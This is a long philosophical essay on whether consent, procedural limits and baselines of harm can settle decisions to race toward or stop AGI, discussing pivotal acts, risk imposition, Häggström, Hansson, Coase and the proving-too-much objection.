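# If Every Choice About AGI Is Unilateral, Do Procedural Limits Still Bind?

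## The argument and the objection that it proves too much

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. Several companies are trying to build one, and some of their own staff think the attempt could kill everyone. Most people have agreed neither to the attempt nor to going without AGI, and if AGI would cure diseases, some of them will die because it was delayed. Consent therefore seems unable to settle whether to build AGI, which would leave only the expected harms of each choice to compare.

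Suppose a developer is close to AGI. Its managers believe that the system will be safe and will save millions of lives, and that some of those people will die with every month of delay, so they refuse to stop. Government officials look at the same research and believe that the system will probably kill everyone, so they send soldiers to shut down the developer's data centres. The managers say that stopping would impose deaths on people who never agreed to it, and the officials say the same of continuing. Both sides are sure of their calculations, so if this reasoning permits one side's choice, it permits the other's equally.

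The case is invented, but each half has a milder counterpart in the politics of 2026. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September that not building the technology "deprives humanity of benefits" or leaves it to authoritarian powers, according to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). He was also asking the industry to slow down, so he is not the developer in the example. Later that month, US lawmakers unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, as Barrett reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). The bill would also pause work on systems that take more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train, until a federal review process is running. Violators could face up to twenty years in prison. The Senate bill and its House companion were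 still in committee when Landes wrote *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* after the November elections. President Trump opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, which Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks would be hard to find at today's level of concern.

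### The terms, and the quarrel over pivotal acts

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. Journalists use the word more loosely. Business Today's *Machine vs. man* applies it to any AI system that outperforms humans, and VOA uses "SI" as another name for AI in general.

Risk imposition means exposing another person to a chance of harm by one's own choice, as a driver who runs a red light does to a pedestrian even if neither is hurt. Racing means continuing to build towards AGI in competition with others. Stopping means halting or delaying that work. A developer can stop by its own choice, which leaves its rivals free to carry on, or a law can stop every developer in one country, or a treaty can stop them in many. The Sanders bill would be stopping by law.

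A pivotal act is a single large action, usually imagined as using advanced AI, that ends the danger of others building unsafe AI. A 2015 entry on the website Arbital defined the term strictly, requiring the action to make a large positive difference a billion years later. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022) complains that people stretch the term to cover anything that delays AGI for a few years or decades.

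The dispute over such acts raised the question of who may act for everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, gave the best-known example: using an AI to burn all GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI systems. He thought that nothing much weaker would keep the next laboratory from destroying the world a few months later. Burning the GPUs would also destroy the property of people in every country, none of whom would have had a say. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch preferred that many institutions and states bring about the change piece by piece, partly because a laboratory that plans to act alone frightens its rivals into hurrying. His sample outcome included a network of devices that would physically shut down any equipment that seemed to be running rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked in reply what violence would fall on countries that did not want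 their computers monitored. Spreading the work over many actors does not answer this objection. If forty governments build the network together, no single actor has made the decision alone, so it is not unilateral, but the people of a forty-first country may still not have agreed to it.

People also disagree about whether safety needs any act of this kind. In the comments under *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, one reader argued that AGI destroys the world by default, and that no smooth process leads from here to a good future without major deliberate actions. Another replied by comparing AI with a nuclear power plant, which engineers make safe with many layers of defence and seldom with one heroic intervention. If layers of defence are enough, there may never be a moment when somebody has to decide for the whole world in a single act, though the developer and the government in the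 example both think that moment has come.

### Six steps

Both rely on the same reasoning. The version below is a reconstruction, because different people hold different parts of it and nobody quoted in this section holds all of it.

1. Building AGI imposes a risk on everyone, and they have not agreed to bear it.
2. Stopping imposes costs on everyone, and they have not agreed to those either.
3. So no option has the consent of the people whom it affects.
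4. So lack of consent cannot rank the options.
5. So only expected harms and benefits can rank them, and these alone decide what is legitimate.
6. So an actor that is sure of its own estimates may act on them.

Step 5 is the reduction to expected harm. Step 6 is the licence, and it is the step that worries people.

*AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, a 2023 forum essay, makes a full case for step 1. In the essay's view, a man may risk his own life on a bet that could make him rich. A developer of AGI, however, also risks everyone else's life, including the lives of people who have never heard of AI. The developer may reply that everyone gains if the bet succeeds. The essay's answer is the example of a man whom a stranger seizes in an alley, drugs, and gives laser surgery for short-sightedness. Even if the surgery improves his sight, he has a complaint, because the stranger took the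 choice away from him. A good result therefore doesn't supply the missing permission, which is also why the definition of risk imposition leaves open whether the harm occurs.

The size of the risk matters less to step 1 than one might expect, so long as it is more than trivial. Some insiders think it is high. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 after working there and at OpenAI, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", AFP reported. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, gave a probability above 10% that misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) will drive humanity extinct within the decade, according to Business Today. These are informed judgements, and nobody can measure the risk directly. It is also hard to claim that the public has tacitly consented. Wiblin cites polling in which 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too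 quickly and 2% too slowly, though polling isn't a vote and this covers only one country.

The essayist also thinks that AGI would be an imposition even if it worked exactly as its makers intended, because it would remake the world according to their values. He or she imagines the makers explaining their plan to each of the eight billion people alive, one at a time, and handing each a gun with permission to shoot. The essayist guesses that the makers would be dead before the hundredth visitor. This argument is weaker than the one about extinction because it works best if one system wins outright, which the extinction argument doesn't need to assume. A reader objected that if one company builds an AGI that serves only its owner, another can sell one that serves its customers.

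Amodei's remark about depriving humanity of benefits supports step 2, though he wasn't writing about consent. The reconstruction adds that the people who lose those benefits never agreed to lose them. A patient whose disease an AGI might have cured has no more say in a ban on AGI than in its launch. The essayist would say this loss is smaller, because the specialised AI tools the essay proposes in place of AGI might deliver many of the same cures. Step 2 still holds if any loss remains. A critic can still deny that withholding a benefit imposes a loss, and the answer then depends on the baseline, the situation against which an act counts as making someone worse off.

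Step 3 then needs the list of options to be complete. Amodei says that Anthropic has looked for a middle way between not building and building too fast, and he now wants a slower pace than before. But a slower pace leaves some of the risk and adds some of the delay, and not everyone has agreed to either. The essayist concedes that nobody can hold a worldwide referendum on every invention. Step 3 is close to certain if consent requires every affected person to agree, but it is open to challenge if a laxer standard is enough, such as a vote or a parliament's decision.

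Step 4 assumes that every option lacks consent in the same way and to the same degree. If none of the flats a buyer can afford has a lift, the lack of one can't help her choose between them unless it is worse in some than in others, as it would be if one flat were on the first floor and another on the ninth. The essayist does not treat consent this way. She or he allows that low enough odds of extinction and large enough benefits might make AGI "at best a necessary evil", but counts the loss of choice as a separate harm to be weighed with the others.

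A numerical example illustrates the last two steps. The expected harm of an option is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up. Suppose everyone agrees that stopping would lead to 100 million deaths, and that the only danger in building is the death of all eight billion people, with probability *p*. The expected number of deaths from building is then 8 billion × *p*, which is lower than the number from stopping whenever *p* is below 100 million ÷ 8 billion, or 1.25%. The government's officials put *p* at 10%, so they expect 800 million deaths from building and conclude that they must stop it. The developer's managers put *p* at 0.1%, so they expect 8 million and conclude that they must go on. All these figures except the world's population are made up for the example (the philosopher Nick Bostrom carefully makes a comparison of this general kind in a 2026 paper).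 Both sides calculate correctly and disagree only because they use different values of *p*, which neither can measure, and the licence permits each to act on its own value.

The essayist does not grant the licence. The essayist forecasts that frightened states might bomb data centres even if the AGI inside were perfectly aligned, but this does not imply that they would be entitled to. The essayist instead argues that nobody should build AGI, and that a ban on all parties might be the only arrangement each could accept. A person can therefore firmly accept step 1 without accepting step 6.

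### Proving too much

The standard objection to the six steps is that they prove too much. An argument proves too much when its reasoning would equally support another conclusion that its defenders reject. The Slate Star Codex blog post *Proving Too Much* (2013) gives the example of a believer who says that nobody can be an atheist, because nobody can disprove the existence of God. Nobody can disprove the existence of Bigfoot either, so the same reasoning would forbid disbelief in Bigfoot, which the believer presumably doesn't want.

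The unwanted conclusion here is the licence, which arises in two ways. First, it is the next step of the argument. Someone who defends the developer may want to stop at step 5, but step 6 equally justifies soldiers who come to stop the developer. Second, the steps apply almost unchanged to other cases. A laboratory that plans to burn all the world's GPUs can say that burning them imposes harms nobody agreed to, that leaving them alone imposes risks nobody agreed to, and that its own estimates favour burning. Two parties can each have permission to defeat the other without formal contradiction, as boxers do. But boxers have agreed to fight, whereas this conflict also affects everyone else, without their agreement.

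The objection is quick to make but vague. A reader of Slate Star Codex pointed out that it shows an argument has a flaw somewhere without showing where. In *On Proving Too Much*, Mizrahi distinguishes three things people may mean by it. His main example is Anselm's proof that God exists because God is the greatest conceivable being and existing is greater than not existing. Gaunilo answered that the same reasoning would prove the existence of a perfect island. A critic who thinks the reasoning is valid must conclude that one of Anselm's premises is false, while one who accepts the premises must conclude that the reasoning is invalid. Or the critic may claim only that the proof is inconclusive, giving God's existence some support without settling it. We cannot tell from the island example alone which of these critics is right.

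Someone who dislikes the licence can therefore reject a premise. Step 2 is an obvious candidate because of the doubt about baselines, but step 1 can also be challenged. A reader of *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* objected that the essay itself proves too much, since its basic complaint, that inventors change the world for people who had no say, applies equally to industrialisation. The essayist's partial answer is that most inventions are passive tools, while an AGI would act on its creator's values by itself. It is debatable whether that difference is enough, but the extinction risk does not depend on it.

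Another reply is to look for a missing premise, which could belong in at least two places. The move from step 4 to step 5 assumes that, without consent, expected harm is the only standard left. That ignores procedural constraints, which are requirements on how someone makes a decision, such as whether the people at risk get a warning or whether outsiders can check the figures. A developer can meet or violate these even when unanimous consent is unattainable. The gap between steps 5 and 6 is wider, because step 5 is about what makes an option legitimate and step 6 is about whose opinion of it counts. Someone can believe that expected harm decides everything and still deny that a developer's own estimate of *p* is good enough to act on. Similarly, a patient's survival may depend entirely on the right dose, but that doesn't entitle every confident relative to administer it.

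The remaining reply is to accept the conclusion. The objection works only on people who find the licence intolerable. Someone convinced that the world ends by default might say that a confident actor should act without worrying about who appointed it. This position is consistent, but it has to apply to every side. A developer that claims the licence must also grant it to the government that sends the soldiers and to every rival laboratory with a different value of *p*.

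## What it means to call an option unilateral or unconsented

People who call a choice about AGI unilateral may mean that one actor makes it, that the people it affects have not agreed to it, that those people cannot opt out, or that someone uses force or deception to bring it about. A burglary has all four properties, but most choices have only some of them. A woman who paints her house purple decides alone, and her neighbours have to look at it without having agreed, but she forces and deceives nobody. When ten governments build a dam, no single actor decides, but police may still have to remove villagers from the valley by force.

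Strictly speaking, a decision is unilateral only if one actor makes it, and unconsented only if the people who bear its risks or burdens have not agreed to it. The table scores five options on all four properties.

| Option | One actor decides | Some of those affected have not agreed | They cannot opt out | Force or deception against someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory continues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, unless it hides the danger |
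| A laboratory halts its own work | Yes | Yes | Partly: rivals may still supply the benefits | No |
| A state bans AGI at home by law | Abroad it looks that way; at home a legislature votes | Yes | Yes for residents, unless they move | Yes, openly: it threatens violators with punishment |
| States agree a treaty | No | Yes | Partly: a state can refuse to sign, a citizen cannot | Yes, openly, if the signatories enforce it |
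| One actor secretly disables all rivals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, both |

All five options score the same only in the column on agreement. A laboratory that carries on has not asked the eight billion people it puts at risk, and one that halts has not asked its shareholders or the patients who hoped for a cure. A national ban binds the developers who lobbied against it, and a treaty signed by every government would still have opponents among the citizens. So step 3 of the argument, that no option has the consent of the people it affects, is true if consent means everyone's consent. But not every choice about AGI is unilateral, because a treaty isn't. A race among five laboratories is the result of five unilateral decisions rather than one, and perhaps none of the laboratories wanted it.

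Some of the scores are debatable. The table counts force and deception only when they are used as means, as with soldiers, prison sentences, sabotage and lies. The forum essay *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* would presumably count a lethal risk as force in itself, which would give the laboratory that continues a "yes" in the last column too. Whether people can opt out of one laboratory's halt depends on its rivals. If only one laboratory could build AGI, its halt would bind everybody.

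The last column may matter most. The philosopher O'Neill (2003), in *Some limits of informed consent*, doubts that consent is valuable because it supports autonomy, a word with too many meanings. She thinks a better reason to take consent seriously is that it assures patients that nobody is deceiving or coercing them. If she is right, a laboratory that openly halts and an actor that secretly disables its rivals differ in the respect that makes consent valuable, even though neither asked for anyone's consent.

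It doesn't follow that all compulsion is wrong. In her work on public health, O'Neill argues that individual consent cannot settle whether to provide or withhold a public good, so some compulsion is unavoidable and the useful question is how much is just. A city cannot treat the water for one flat but not for the flat next door, so it has to make one choice for both. Similarly, people who want to gamble on AGI must share a planet with people who don't.

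### Why not everyone can have a veto

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) starts with a case in which consent works well. A passenger is in a taxi with their two closest relatives. A bridge ahead has begun to lift for a ship, and the impatient driver asks whether to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passenger says no, as anyone would in real life.

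Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to release the model GPT-5. He thinks three differences call for more restraint from Altman than from the driver. Nobody has a reliable probability of catastrophe for a new AI model, the stakes are vastly larger, and the driver at least asks. The larger stakes seem to me to count both for and against restraint, because the possible benefits of AI are also much larger than five minutes saved.

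The taxi is an easy case because it holds four people who can all hear each other, and they lose almost nothing if one of them refuses.

If one passenger were having a heart attack, that passenger might die because of the five minutes, and giving the others a veto would no longer look harmless. Decisions about AGI affect eight billion people, some of whom are ill, so a veto may not be harmless there either.

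Häggström's historical precedent is closer in scale. Before the first nuclear test, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them looked into it and found this very unlikely, but their report called further work "highly desirable". The people in charge went ahead with the test in July 1945 without asking the rest of the world. Physicists now know that the atmosphere couldn't have ignited, but the people in charge didn't know that at the time.

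Häggström, drawing on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, rejects the idea of giving everybody the protection of informed consent that a patient has. If each person has a veto, any project that affects many people becomes impossible, and technological progress stops. Hansson thinks anything less than a veto shouldn't be called "informed consent", because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". A patient can refuse an operation without preventing other patients from having one, but nobody can refuse a dam or an AGI only for themselves.

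Hansson has other doubts about applying informed consent outside medicine. One is that planners often cannot say exactly who is affected. AGI avoids this problem, at least among people now alive, because it affects everyone. He also objects that informed consent asks people to accept or reject a finished proposal, when they should help work out the alternatives. This objection applies fully to AGI, since a referendum on whether to build it or ban it would give voters no way to choose a slower pace, or specialised medical AI and nothing more general.

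Vetoes also block each other. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), Hansson points out that if a risk requires the actual consent of everyone exposed to it, you can forbid me to drive in your town and I can forbid you to heat your house with coal, which leads to "a society of stalemates". He adds that actual consent is little help when every option carries risk and all parties claim a right to be free of the risks that others impose. This is the situation with AGI, where one frightened person could veto building it and one developer or one patient could veto a ban. If both vetoes hold, neither course is permissible, but one of them will happen anyway. A unanimity rule therefore favours whatever happens without agreement, which at present is that laboratories continue building.

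### Rights that allow some risk

The same difficulty arises for anyone who believes in a right not to be put at risk. Almost everything people do puts somebody else at some risk, so a strict right against risk would forbid almost everything. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. Häggström observes that even crossing a street could set off a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. He puts the chance above 10⁻³⁰, and mentions the wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo that led to the First World War.

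Robert Nozick, who raised the problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), didn't think a believer in rights could solve it by ignoring risks below some probability. As Hansson recounts, Nozick's reason was that the natural rights tradition has no minimum for harms that are certain, so even stealing a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. A minimum for probabilities would be odd in the same tradition, which also gives no basis for choosing one.

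McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, holds that people have a right not to have risks imposed on them, but that this right is not absolute. Suppose I suddenly need a drug to save my life, and you have plenty of it at home but are away on holiday. I may take a little without your consent, but I then owe you compensation. The debt shows that I infringed your right, even though I was permitted to. McCarthy treats risks in the same way. He measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability, so a 10% chance of a ten-unit harm counts as one unit. The greater the burden, the more good an action must do to justify it. A Sunday drive that exposes someone by the roadside to a one-in-a-million chance of death needs very little justification. In normal circumstances, no amount of good would justify exposing a person to high levels of radiation.

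On this scale, the lack of consent matters much more in some cases than in others. A 10% chance of extinction gives each person a one-in-ten chance of death, which is 100,000 times the risk from the Sunday drive. Even if the chance were 0.1%, as the confident managers in the earlier example believed, it would be 1,000 times the risk from the drive. McCarthy holds that some risks are permissible only if the person consents, and a one-in-ten chance of death seems to belong in that class if any risk does.

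Stopping is harder to place on the scale. McCarthy's right is a right against others imposing risks of harm, and whether a ban imposes death on a patient whose cure came too late depends on the baseline, as step 2 does. A ban would also leave some people who could be compensated, while extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation. A government that closes a laboratory can pay the shareholders and support the families of patients, though it cannot pay the patients who have died.

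Hansson permits some risks on different grounds. He starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, which other considerations can override. His preliminary rule permits exposing a person to a risk only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. He doesn't just weigh total benefits against the risk, because one person could then bear all the danger for another's profit. Requiring each risk to benefit the person exposed to it would be too strict, since a stranger's car journey is no use to me. But I gain from a system in which we may both drive. Hansson extends this to longer chains of exchange, in which I live near a factory that makes your goods and you live near one that makes mine. The system must also be equitable, because otherwise a class of workers might bear nearly all the danger and gain barely enough to make the system worth joining.

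A laboratory racing to build AGI would have trouble meeting this rule. Drivers endanger one another more or less equally, but hardly anyone outside the AI industry puts its managers at comparable risk. The laboratory would have to show that each person at risk can expect to gain, and to gain a fair share. A ban could also fail the rule, for example if a woman has a year to live and only a rapid breakthrough could save her.

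### Consent in degrees and forms

People also disagree about how much risk they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would tolerate for the sake of continued AI development. Häggström reports that Aaronson set his own at 2% in 2023, reasoning that much else threatens humanity and AI might save us from it. Häggström doesn't name his own figure, but says it is far below the present risk, which he judges to be in double-digit percentages. He wants developers to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

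If each person could veto building AGI, the person with the lowest Faust parameter in the world would decide whether anyone may build it. If bans also needed unanimous consent, the person with the highest Faust parameter would decide whether anyone may be stopped.

Häggström also warns against applying the figure to each release separately. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it would seem acceptable for GPT-6, and for each new version of Claude, Gemini and the rest. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98 to the power *n*, which falls below one half at the 35th. Someone who accepts a 2% risk for one release hasn't consented to the risk of more than 50% that comes with 35 of them.

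Häggström rejects individual vetoes but still thinks the companies need "democratically legitimate collective consent". He expects their plans to disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society even if nobody dies, and going ahead without clear democratic consent seems to him an injustice to everyone. He asks for elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters are well informed. In August 2025 he wrote that "we have none of this". The Sanders bill, unveiled about a year later, at least gives American voters a definite proposal to question candidates about. But Americans make up only about 4% of the people at risk, and an election in one country cannot give the consent of people in others. Häggström wants binding international agreements soon after American regulation.

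A vote is only one possible form of collective consent. In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong distinguishes explicit, implied and hypothetical consent to large-scale interventions in the climate. He warns against insisting on explicit consent alone, because that insistence comes from a particular ideal of political order that is open to debate.

Implied and hypothetical consent also face difficulties with AGI. People give implied consent through their actions, as a diner who orders a meal agrees to pay for it. Someone who uses a chatbot may have agreed to the company's terms this way, but hardly to a risk of extinction, which she would face even if she had never used a computer. Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under suitable conditions, and Hansson objects that they might use different rules for deciding under risk. In the earlier example, stopping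 leads to 100 million deaths. If everyone accepts a 1% probability that building kills all eight billion people, building leads to 80 million expected deaths, fewer than stopping. A person who minimises expected deaths would agree to build, while one who guards against the worst outcome would agree to stop. Neither seems unreasonable, so there may be no fact about what everyone would have agreed to.

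Voting and explicit agreement are enough to cast doubt on step 4, the claim that lack of consent cannot rank the options. This claim holds if only unanimous consent counts, because every option lacks it. But if consent comes in degrees or forms, the options differ. A treaty that many elected parliaments have ratified after public debate has more consent behind it than one laboratory's decision, and secret sabotage has almost none. This ranking doesn't favour stopping as such. If the same parliaments voted to build AGI together, their project would have more consent behind it than a ban that one president imposed by decree.

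A defender of step 4 can reply that a majority's consent is not the consent of the minority. If five billion people vote for a ban and three billion vote against it, the three billion have still not agreed. Delegation doesn't do much to solve this, because choosing a representative for her views on taxes doesn't mean a voter has accepted a risk of extinction or given up a cure. Häggström grants that without individual vetoes, some citizens will be affected by things they never consented to. Some writers would override even a collective refusal. In *Earned Consent*, Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue that the consent of states and their citizens to solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, is not absolute.

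The reply is right about the word "consent". An outvoted person has not consented, and if she has a duty to obey, it must come from something else, as theories of authority without consent maintain. But this point supports step 4 while making step 5 harder to defend. Step 5 says that only expected harms and benefits remain once consent has dropped out. If votes don't count as consent, an open vote still differs from secret sabotage in some other way. Whether people can opt out and whether anyone lies to them are also differences in something other than consent. A defender of step 5 now has to show that none of these differences matters in its own right.

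## Choosing the baseline against which risk counts as imposed

Step 2 of the argument is that stopping imposes losses on people who never agreed to them. Whether this is true depends on what we compare stopping with. Suppose a hotel that has served free breakfasts for years stops serving them, and no other hotel in town serves breakfast. Its guests have lost a breakfast if the baseline is last year, but nothing if the baseline is the other hotels. Two guests could therefore agree on the facts and still disagree about whether they had lost anything.

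People who argue about AGI use at least four baselines, and they often switch between them without noticing.

### Four baselines

The simplest baseline is the present state of affairs. An act then imposes on someone if it leaves them worse off than they are now. *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, by Unruh, defends the view that one kind of harm is a loss of well-being over time. On this baseline, a developer that might kill everyone imposes a risk, because people could lose the lives they now have, while any cure it produces is a gain. A ban merely fails to benefit a patient who has no cure today. She will get worse as her illness advances, but Unruh distinguishes the harm a person suffers from the act of harming, and her harm seems to come from the illness rather than the ban. The ban does impose on the developer's engineers, who would lose their current jobs.

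"The present" can mean two different baselines, either the state of the world now or the course it will take if nobody interferes. In the second case, companies are improving AI quickly and sick people are dying, and a ban would change that course. Nick Bostrom has this second baseline in mind when he likens AGI to risky surgery for a fatal condition.

Another candidate is a world in which nobody builds AGI but medicine still improves, partly through specialised AI tools. Against this baseline, a developer of AGI imposes a risk, because nobody in that world faces extinction from AGI. A ban on AGI leaves patients as well off as they are in the baseline, unless it is so broad that it also blocks the specialised tools. The ban does impose on anyone imprisoned for violating it.

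The inaction baseline is what would happen if this particular actor did nothing. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) states a similar philosophical account of harm, on which someone is harmed when things go worse for her than they otherwise would have. If the government did nothing, developers would continue and might cure the patient, so a ban imposes on her the loss of that chance. A developer without rivals imposes the whole risk of extinction, because nobody else would build AGI if it didn't. With rivals, it imposes only the difference it makes to that risk, so if the probability of extinction is 10% with this developer in the race and 9% without it, the developer imposes one percentage point.

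"Doing nothing" can be hard to define. A training run that is under way will finish unless somebody intervenes, so a laboratory's managers might say they are merely letting it finish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* recounts the philosopher Warren Quinn's reply to this sort of excuse. A man on a moving train sees someone tied to the track. He could stop the train but doesn't, because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn thinks the man kills the person on the track, since the train is acting on his behalf.

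The rights baseline is what people are entitled to, regardless of what they have now. An employer who withholds a month's wages leaves a worker no poorer than she was yesterday, but still harms her. The philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in Tahzib's *What Is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, wrote that one can harm a person by "denying him what is due to him". A developer who exposes people to a serious chance of death imposes on them if they have a right against such exposure. A ban imposes on patients if they have a right to the cure, and on developers if they have a right to do the research.

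The table applies each baseline to two acts. In one, a laboratory trains a frontier model (one at the limit of what AI can do) that might turn out to be AGI. In the other, a government bans such training.

| Baseline | Training the model | Banning the training | Do both impose on the public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present state | Imposes a risk of death; cures are gains | Imposes on developers, who lose work and money; patients merely do not gain | No, only training does |
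| Nobody builds AGI | Imposes a risk of death; cures are gains | Imposes the burdens of enforcement; patients merely go without | Only if enforcement burdens the public |
| This actor does nothing | Imposes whatever risk the laboratory adds to that from its rivals | Imposes the loss of any cures the laboratories would have delivered | Yes if the laboratory has no rivals; with many rivals, perhaps only the ban does |
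| What people have a right to | Imposes a risk that people have a claim against | Imposes on developers if they have a right to the research, and on patients if they have a right to the cure | Only if patients have a right to the cure |

Measured against the inaction baseline, racing and stopping are equal and opposite when there is only one developer. The developer adds both the danger and the cures, and the government removes them. With enough rivals, the government imposes more than any single developer does, because each developer changes little by racing, while a ban changes a great deal. On the other baselines, racing imposes a risk of death on everyone, while stopping mainly deprives developers of their work and investments. Step 2 is still true in a weak sense, since shareholders didn't agree to lose their money, but losing an investment is much less serious than losing a life. Anyone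 who wants to treat racing and stopping as equivalent has to defend the inaction baseline or a right to cures.

### The case for symmetry

*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) argues that harm is reciprocal. Economists used to ask how the law should restrain a factory whose smoke harms its neighbours, but protecting the neighbours harms the factory. In one example, a confectioner's machinery disturbs a doctor next door, and stopping the machinery would mean more doctoring but fewer sweets. For Coase, "the problem is to avoid the more serious harm". A defender of step 2 can say the same about the patient and the people AGI might kill.

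Coase also gave a reason the baseline might not matter. Suppose a rancher's third steer tramples $3 worth of a farmer's crops each year. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, keeping the steer costs him $3. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to give the steer up, so keeping it still costs the rancher $3 he could have had. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it is worth more to him than the $3 plus his other costs. Coase admits that starting from a herd of three is arbitrary, but the third steer still costs $3 when he starts from four. The law therefore determines who pays whom but doesn't affect the number of cattle.

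This works only if bargaining costs nothing, as Coase assumed in that part of the paper. *Understanding the Problem of Social Cost* criticizes economists for preferring Coase's first four sections, which fill seven and a half of the forty-four pages, to the rest, where he discusses the costs of bargaining. Those costs would be enormous for AGI. Eight billion people cannot negotiate with a handful of laboratories, and no laboratory can compensate people after it has killed them. When the parties can't bargain, whoever the law favours at the start keeps the advantage, so the baseline determines the outcome after all.

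Using Coase to defend the six steps is also somewhat circular. He compares the total value of what people gain and lose, which makes baselines unnecessary from the start. This comparison is very close to step 5, the reduction to expected harm, so his argument can't be an independent reason to accept that step.

Some philosophers defend symmetry differently, by doubting that doing harm is worse than allowing it. James Rachels describes two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones arrives intending to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. Rachels thinks Jones is no better than Smith. In *Killing and Starving to Death*, he defines the Equivalence Thesis as the general claim that killing is no worse than letting die. He admits the thesis is radical, and suggests that our contrary intuitions may reflect prejudice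 or selfishness. If he is right, a government that lets 100 million people die of curable diseases acts no better than a developer that kills 100 million.

Psychologists have found another reason to distrust those intuitions. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. When one programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble, but only 22% of another group did when it was described as one in which 400 people would die. The wording moved the baseline from all 600 dying to nobody dying. A developer who says "stopping kills 100 million people" and a critic who says "AGI might have saved 100 million" may likewise be talking about the same deaths.

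In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) worry about status quo bias, which they define as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. One study they cite compared Californian electricity customers who had a very reliable supply with others who had a less reliable but cheaper one. About 60% of the first group preferred their own combination of price and reliability, and fewer than 6% wanted the other group's. The figures were nearly the same for the second group, who also mostly preferred their own combination.

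Bostrom and Ord propose a test to detect the bias. If someone thinks that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall, Bostrom and Ord ask whether lowering it would have good ones. If she rejects that too, she has to explain why the present level is better than the levels just above and below it. Few levels of anything are better than both, so without an explanation they suspect bias. A supporter of a ban on more capable AI faces a similar question. If she doesn't also want AI to be less capable than it is today, she needs to explain why the best level is the one companies had reached when lawmakers wrote the bill.

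She may have a good explanation. AI that can outwit everyone could be far more dangerous than AI that can't, and nobody knows exactly where the danger begins. Bostrom and Ord accept an argument from risk, but only if the expected losses from a change exceed the expected gains, so the argument again depends on disputed probabilities. They also concede that the test is less decisive for very large changes, and AGI would be one. The poll that Wiblin cites suggests that most Americans aren't attached to the present pace anyway.

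Their extended version, the double reversal test, is harder to answer. They imagine that poison in the water supply is about to damage everyone's brain. People take a gene therapy that permanently offsets the damage. Years later the poison disappears, and intelligence rises. Nobody would put the poison back to prevent that rise, so it is hard to see why people who were never poisoned should refuse the therapy.

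A similar story for AGI would begin with a new disease that is about to kill 100 million people and that only AGI can stop. Someone who would accept a given risk of extinction to stop the new disease, but not to cure old diseases that kill as many, seems attached to today's death rate. Someone who would refuse in both cases objects to the risk itself, and the charge of bias fails. Even when the charge succeeds, it applies only to judgments about how good the consequences are. Bostrom and Ord leave open whether some ways of producing good consequences are forbidden.

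### The case against, and a cure within reach

*Harm* discusses an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley in which Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades him to keep them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so the counterfactual account of harm seems to imply that Batman has harmed him. Bradley finds that implausible, because merely failing to benefit someone isn't harming them. A laboratory that halts its own work is in Batman's position, because it has decided not to give people something it had hoped to give them.

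According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Philippa Foot and Quinn explain the difference with two kinds of rights. Negative rights are rights against interference, such as the right not to be killed, and positive rights are rights to help. Both philosophers think negative rights are generally stronger, so killing a person takes more justification than not saving one. Quinn argues that without this priority people would not really own their bodies. If others could injure or kill a man whenever they stood to gain more than he stood to lose, his body would belong to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder objects that a priority for rights over the upper half of the body would protect ownership about as well, so Quinn hasn't shown what is special about negative rights. Fiona Woollard later answers that people own their bodies only if others may neither damage those bodies nor demand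 their use whenever somebody needs help.

This also partly answers Rachels. Quinn's claim is about how much it takes to justify an act. Smith and Jones both lack any justification, so their acts can be equally bad even if one would have been easier to justify. A case from Frances Kamm helps answer the framing experiments. A driver is taking five healthy people to hospital for an antivenom before a plague of snakes arrives, and one healthy person is blocking the road. Everyone stands to lose the life they have, so rewording the case can't turn one side's loss into a missed gain, and it still seems wrong to run over the one.

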